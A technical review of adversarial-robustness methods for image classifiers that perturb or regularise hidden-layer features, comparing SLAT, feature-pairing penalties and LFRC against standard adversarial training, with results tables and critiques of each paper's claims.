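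In the four-pixel network, the example picture has features (0.2, 0), and each logit is five times its feature. Lowering the first feature by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 reduces the margin from 1 to 0. If training multiplies the first layer's weights by ten and divides the last layer's by ten, the features become (2, 0) and the logits stay the same, but the same hidden perturbation reduces the margin only to 0.9. The network now resists the hidden perturbation, but every attack on the pixels works exactly as before.

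Goodfellow and colleagues also tried rotating the hidden activations, a perturbation that a network can't weaken by making the activations larger. Training succeeded, but this regularised the network much less than perturbing the input did. In networks with saturating units, perturbing the hidden layers worked about as well as perturbing the input.

Perturbing the final hidden layer causes a separate problem, because only a linear layer and the output function follow it. A linear layer can't be flat around each training point and still give different points different outputs, so it lacks the capacity to resist the perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues expected training with these perturbations to underfit, meaning that the network would fit even its training data poorly, and they observed this. Their best results from perturbing hidden layers never involved the last one.

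Later methods applied the idea to deeper networks. *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training* (2017), by Swami Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, perturbed intermediate activations in residual networks and reported stronger regularisation than dropout. The method saves computation by reusing gradients from the previous batch. Park and Lee (2021) reported in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* that it was only modestly more robust than FGSM training.

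*Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* (2019), by Mayank Singh and colleagues, found that small perturbations of the hidden layers easily fooled networks that resisted attacks on their input. Singh and colleagues proposed fine-tuning an adversarially trained network on such perturbations, and reported state-of-the-art accuracy under PGD on five datasets.

A sensitive hidden layer is not necessarily a weakness, because the attacker controls only the pixels, and there may be no allowed change to them that produces the harmful hidden perturbation. Singh and colleagues also proposed an attack that uses the latent layers to construct adversarial examples, which tests more directly whether the sensitivity matters.

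### Perturbing several layers in one step

Park and Lee wanted to prevent catastrophic overfitting without the extra computation that GradAlign needs. Their method, SLAT, adds hidden perturbations to FGSM training. Write h_k for the output of layer k, with h₀ for the picture itself. Each training step has four parts:

1. Run the clean picture through the network and backpropagate the loss to the pixels. This also produces the gradient at every hidden layer along the way.
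2. For the picture and each chosen hidden layer, compute δ_k = η_k · sign(∇L), where the gradient is with respect to h_k and η_k is the step size.
3. Run the picture through the network again, adding each δ_k when the computation reaches layer k.
4. Update the weights to lower the loss from this second run.

FGSM training already needs both runs, so the hidden perturbations take almost no extra time. To first order, they raise the loss by

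Σ_k η_k ‖∇L with respect to h_k‖₁

The term for the picture is the usual effect of FGSM. The others make training penalise the loss's sensitivity to the hidden features.

However, FGSM fails when the loss curves, and penalising slopes does not obviously reduce curvature. Park and Lee link the two by approximating the matrix of second derivatives with the outer product of the gradient g with itself. The second-order effect of a perturbation v is then about (v · g)², which is at most ‖v‖²‖g‖₁², so a smaller gradient should mean a smaller error in the linear approximation. The outer-product approximation can fail badly, because a loss that is flat at the original picture may still rise steeply nearby. The argument makes SLAT plausible, but the evidence for it comes from the experiments.

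Networks trained with SLAT had smaller gradients than those trained with the competing methods, both at the input and at the two perturbed hidden layers. The result at the input is more informative, because a network can shrink the gradients at a hidden layer just by enlarging that layer's activations. In the attack direction, plots of the loss were almost straight for SLAT but strongly curved for FGSM training, with or without a random start.

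Park and Lee compared the methods on WideResNet-28-10, with a pixel budget of 8/255 and the same value for the step size at two early hidden layers. PGD took 50 steps from each of ten starts. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 87.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 101 min |
| FGSM with a random start | 90.8% | 3.9% | 0.4% | 100 min |
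| SLAT | 85.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 105 min |
| GradAlign | 82.9% | 48.9% | 46.2% | 298 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 84.9% | 51.6% | 48.7% | 383 min |

Under AutoAttack, SLAT beat the same FGSM training without hidden perturbations by 44.6 points because the FGSM network had collapsed. SLAT trailed two methods that did not collapse, GradAlign by 1.6 points and PGD training by 4.0, but it took 35% of GradAlign's training time and 27% of PGD's. The methods ranked in the same order on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. The abstract's claim that SLAT outperforms other accelerated methods therefore doesn't hold for GradAlign, as Park and Lee acknowledge when they discuss the results.

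SLAT's robustness does not seem to come from gradient masking. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, and the drop for PGD training was slightly larger.

The hidden perturbations themselves evidently prevented the collapse. Shortening the FGSM step by a tenth gave only 3.1% accuracy under PGD, whereas adding hidden perturbations to FGSM with a random start raised accuracy from 3.9% to 45.0%. But they are no longer the only fast way to prevent the collapse, since N-FGSM is about as fast and doesn't perturb any hidden layers.

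The choice of layer matters a great deal. In each of these runs, Park and Lee perturbed the picture as well as the hidden layers:

| Hidden layers perturbed | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two early layers | 85.9% | 47.1% | 44.6% |
| Two late layers | 84.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All four | 81.4% | 47.3% | 43.6% |

A likely reason is that a hidden perturbation affects only the layers after it. Perturbing an early layer tends to keep nearly the whole network close to linear, whereas perturbing a late one still lets the earlier layers curve the loss surface in ways that mislead FGSM. Park and Lee suggest something similar but leave the theory to future work. The late-layer network still labelled 84.6% of clean pictures correctly, so it did not underfit in the way Goodfellow and colleagues described. Perturbing all four layers lowered clean accuracy by 4.5 points without making the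 network more robust, which looks more like underfitting.

### Keeping clean and attacked features together

Instead of perturbing the features directly, a network can attack the picture and then penalise the resulting movement of the features. For a picture x and its attacked copy x′, the usual form is

L + λ · D(h(x), h(x′))

where D measures the difference between the two sets of features. Unlike a penalty on the Jacobian at the clean picture, this one measures the effect of a full-sized attack. It is only as good as that attack, though. If the attack misses the harmful directions, the features can still move far along them.

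Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, applied such a penalty to the features just before the output layer. They started from the one-step adversarial training of Kurakin and colleagues, but kept the clean version of each attacked picture in the batch. With E for the clean features and E′ for the attacked ones, they added

λ₂ · Σ_i ‖E′_i − E_i‖²

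to the training loss. The "bidirectional" version moves both sets of features towards each other. The "pivot" version treats the clean features as fixed and moves only the attacked ones. The two versions gave similar results.

On MNIST, the pivot penalty raised accuracy from 60.2% to 88.9% under an iterated FGSM attack with a budget of 0.3. The strongest attack, by Carlini and Wagner, searched for the smallest L∞ change that would fool the network on each of 100 digits. That change exceeded the budget for 46 digits without the penalty and 82 with it.

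On CIFAR-10, the penalty alone helped much less. Na and colleagues therefore combined it with two ways of adding more varied attacks. Ensemble training uses one-step attacks built on other, undefended networks. Cascade training uses iterated attacks built on an already defended network, because Na and colleagues found such attacks transfer well between networks trained in the same way. The table gives their results for a 110-layer ResNet. The last column is the number of pictures, out of 100, that survived the Carlini-Wagner attack.

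| Training method | Clean | FGSM, 16/255 | Iterated FGSM, 4/255 | Carlini-Wagner, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step training | 92.3% | 95.2% | 9.2% | 4 |
| With the pivot penalty | 92.3% | 91.6% | 20.9% | 7 |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 72.9% | 21.1% | 6 |
| Ensemble with the pivot penalty | 91.3% | 54.5% | 38.3% | 16 |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 66.7% | 33.4% | 5 |
| Cascade with the pivot penalty | 91.5% | 69.1% | 42.5% | 15 |

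Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, networks trained with the penalty classified three more pictures correctly with ordinary one-step training and ten more with either of the other two methods. The first gain could easily be chance. The other two are probably real, but the networks still misclassified about 85% of pictures at half the usual budget.

FGSM would have led to the wrong choice among these six networks, because the best and worst networks under FGSM swapped places under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Accuracy of 95.2% under attack, compared with 92.3% on clean pictures, is also a clear case of label leaking, although training had used the least-likely-class attack, which does not use the true label.

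Na and colleagues offer an explanation that does not require the true label. In a similar 20-layer network, the gradient at the attacked image pointed, on average, slightly against the gradient at the original image for perturbations between about 1/255 and 3/255. Moving further in the FGSM direction then lowers the loss, so a larger one-step attack can do less damage than a smaller one.

Like logit pairing, the penalty favours small values, and Na and colleagues saw the features shrink. Raising λ₂ improved accuracy under iterated attacks but lowered clean accuracy, and training diverged when λ₂ was above 0.3.

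Schwartz and Ditzler (2021), in *Bolstering Adversarial Robustness with Latent Disparity Regularization*, extended the comparison to the hidden layers in general. Their loss function penalises differences between the hidden representations of clean and attacked images. They report significant gains on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at several attack budgets, with a small drop in clean accuracy.

Those gains are relative to an undefended network and three other defences. The first penalises the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix, a measure of sensitivity, at the last layer. The second removes the perturbation with an autoencoder, and the third trains on pictures with Gaussian noise. None of these is ordinary adversarial training of the classifier, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the penalty and how much from training on attacked pictures.

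### Comparing relations between pictures

In *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023) observed that, even in adversarially trained networks, clean images of the same class had more similar features than attacked ones did. Their method, LFRC, penalises the network when the similarities among the attacked images in a batch differ from those among the clean images. They used AutoAttack to compare the same adversarial training with and without this penalty.

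It first averages each feature channel over the picture and scales the resulting vector to length 1. The product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity. If M_ij is the similarity of clean pictures i and j, M′_ij is the similarity of their attacked copies, and B is the number of pictures in the batch, the penalty is

(1/B²) · Σ_i Σ_j exp(|M′_ij − M_ij|)

Because the vectors have a fixed length, the network can't lower this penalty by shrinking its features. But the penalty depends only on how the features relate to one another, not on where they are. Suppose an attack gave every cat in the batch the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat. The cats' features would still resemble one another and differ from the dogs', so the penalty could stay at its minimum while the network misclassified every cat and dog. The cross-entropy on attacked pictures has to prevent this.

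The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with each penalty-trained network next to its own baseline.

| Network and baseline | Without LFRC | With LFRC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, PGD training | 46.77% | 47.55% | 0.78 |
| ResNet-18, TRADES | 48.30% | 49.39% | 1.09 |
| ResNet-18, logit pairing | 47.42% | 48.18% | 0.76 |
| WideResNet-28-10, PGD training | 48.87% | 49.46% | 0.59 |
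| WideResNet-28-10, TRADES | 51.60% | 51.75% | 0.15 |
| WideResNet-28-10, logit pairing | 48.17% | 48.77% | 0.60 |

All six changes are positive, as are the three for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which range from 1.3 to 1.7 points. This consistency suggests a small real effect. Testing with FGSM alone would not have shown the first of these gains, because accuracy under FGSM fell from 56.67% to 56.57% when LFRC was added to PGD training.

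Other results in the paper make the effect look fragile. Replacing the exponential with the absolute difference gave 46.63%, slightly below the baseline without a penalty. For small differences d, exp(d) is close to 1 + d, so the two penalties should train similar networks. Yet their results differ by more than the gain, which suggests that variation between runs may be about as large as the gain. Liu and colleagues give single figures with no measure of that variation. They also chose the best version of each network by its accuracy under PGD on the test set.

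LFRC's effect also depended on its position. Placed after the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, it gave the 47.55% in the table. Placed after any one of the first three, it gave between 45.91% and 46.52%, below the baseline. Two of those three networks still beat the baseline under 20-step PGD, so testing with PGD alone would have made them look like improvements.

Na and colleagues also got their best results by applying the penalty near the output, whereas hidden perturbations worked best in early layers. These findings are compatible because a consistency penalty measures what the preceding layers do to a perturbed picture, while a hidden perturbation tests only the layers that follow. A late penalty therefore constrains nearly the whole network, and a hidden perturbation has to come early to test as much of it.

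Liu and colleagues also report 50.1% accuracy under PGD for standard training with LFRC, about the same as for adversarial training. That would be remarkable for a penalty on relations alone, but they give no AutoAttack figure for it. The ALP network that Engstrom and colleagues defeated was likewise trained on attacked images only through its pairing term, so this version of LFRC needs a stronger test.

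### What has raised the record

RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, is the usual reference for current results. It reports accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts results from adaptive attacks, since a defence might be tuned to AutoAttack. Its rules generally exclude defences that behave randomly or run an optimisation loop when classifying an image, because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench's maintainers note that this criticism does not apply to defences with provable guarantees.

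*Initial Query*, a language-model test prompt on Nicholas Carlini's website, contains a copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard from around 2024. The top network scored 71.07% under AutoAttack and 93.27% on clean images, and the second scored 70.69% and 93.25%. The record may well be higher now. The best LFRC network scored 51.75%, more than 19 points below the top network on that leaderboard.

Extra data is the most obvious difference. Both leading networks trained on 50 million synthetic pictures in addition to CIFAR-10's own 50,000. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the second entry, is a 2023 paper on training with pictures from diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Both networks are also much larger than a ResNet-18. The top entry, a 2023 paper on network design, led the second by 0.38 points. If the two were trained in the same way,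 the top entry's changes to the architecture contributed little compared with the data and the size of the network.

Perturbing or averaging the network's weights has also helped more than latent penalties in direct comparisons. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial weight perturbation, which trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its own weights, raised the accuracy of PGD training under AutoAttack from 46.77% to 49.12%, a gain of 2.35 points and three times the gain from LFRC. Adding LFRC as well raised accuracy by about another point, to 50.18%. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, weight averaging gave PGD training an even larger gain.

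LFRC's gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller for WideResNet-28-10 than for ResNet-18, and smallest for the strongest baseline. A latent penalty could still help the largest networks, but these comparisons give little reason to expect a large gain.

### Accuracy and displacement in 48 small networks

Feature-consistency penalties are based on the assumption that a network becomes more robust when attacks move its features less. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) appear to challenge this. They report that ranking defences by accuracy under attack can give the opposite order to ranking them by feature stability.

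They trained 48 small, fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST digits. Three had no defence, and the other 45 covered three kinds of adversarial training, five budgets and three random seeds. The kinds of training differed only in how they turned the gradient g into a single step:

- FGSM uses ε · sign(g).
- The "l₂ attack" uses ε · g/‖g‖₂.
- The "l∞ attack" uses ε · g/‖g‖∞.

Ismalej and colleagues measured stability by comparing each clean picture's features in the last hidden layer with those of its attacked copy. Their main measure, normalised displacement, is the average distance between clean pictures and their attacked copies, divided by the median distance between clean pictures. They calculated it after compressing the features to three dimensions with M-PHATE, a visualisation method.

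The reported conflict comes from testing each network on the attack used to train it. In those tests, the l∞-trained network looks the most robust because it loses the least accuracy, but it has the largest average displacement of the three defended networks at medium and larger budgets. The table shows the results at the largest budget when all the networks face FGSM instead. That budget is 32/255 for FGSM and the l∞ attack, and 2 for the l₂ attack.

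| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost under own attack | Accuracy lost under FGSM | Displacement under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.3% | – | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| FGSM | 85.9% | 32.6 points | 32.6 points | 0.206 |
| l₂ attack | 89.7% | 39.8 points | 41.2 points | about 0.24 |
| l∞ attack | 91.4% | 17.3 points | 72.1 points | 0.300 |

Under FGSM, the networks rank in the same order by accuracy loss and by displacement. The FGSM-trained network has the smallest of both, and the undefended network has the largest. The order also matches among the defended networks at 8/255 and 16/255, but at the two smallest budgets they are too close together for their order to mean much.

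The l∞-trained network looked robust because the l∞ attack was weak. Despite that attack's name, the most harmful linear step in the L∞ norm is FGSM. The l∞ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only the most sensitive pixel moves by the full ε and the others move by less. At the largest ε, its perturbations had an average Euclidean length of 0.64, compared with 2.63 for FGSM. Even the undefended network kept 51.4% accuracy under the l∞ attack, but only 3.8% under FGSM.

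Under the l∞ attack, the l∞-trained network lost 17.3 points, more than the FGSM-trained network (10.2) or the l₂-trained one (13.9). The apparent conflict between accuracy and stability thus arises mainly because the networks were tested against attacks of unequal strength. Ismalej and colleagues report that the rankings agree when the networks face the same attack, and they attribute the disagreement to the choice of attack, but they present the reversal in the abstract without that qualification.

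A weaker form of their claim, that displacement and accuracy are not interchangeable, does hold. Compared with ordinary training, l∞ training reduced displacement under FGSM by 28% but the loss of accuracy by only 16%. This is expected, because displacement measures how far the features move but not whether they move towards a decision boundary. The M-PHATE compression also links each clean picture to its attacked copy before calculating their positions, so distances in the compressed space partly reflect the method rather than the network.

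The agreement under FGSM fits the assumption behind feature-consistency penalties but supports them only weakly. All the attacks took a single step, and the largest L∞ budget was less than half the usual 0.3 for MNIST. Ismalej and colleagues suggest that the FGSM-trained network's lower clean accuracy at the largest budget may come from the known instability of one-step training. That network's lead in both rankings might not hold under an attack with more steps.
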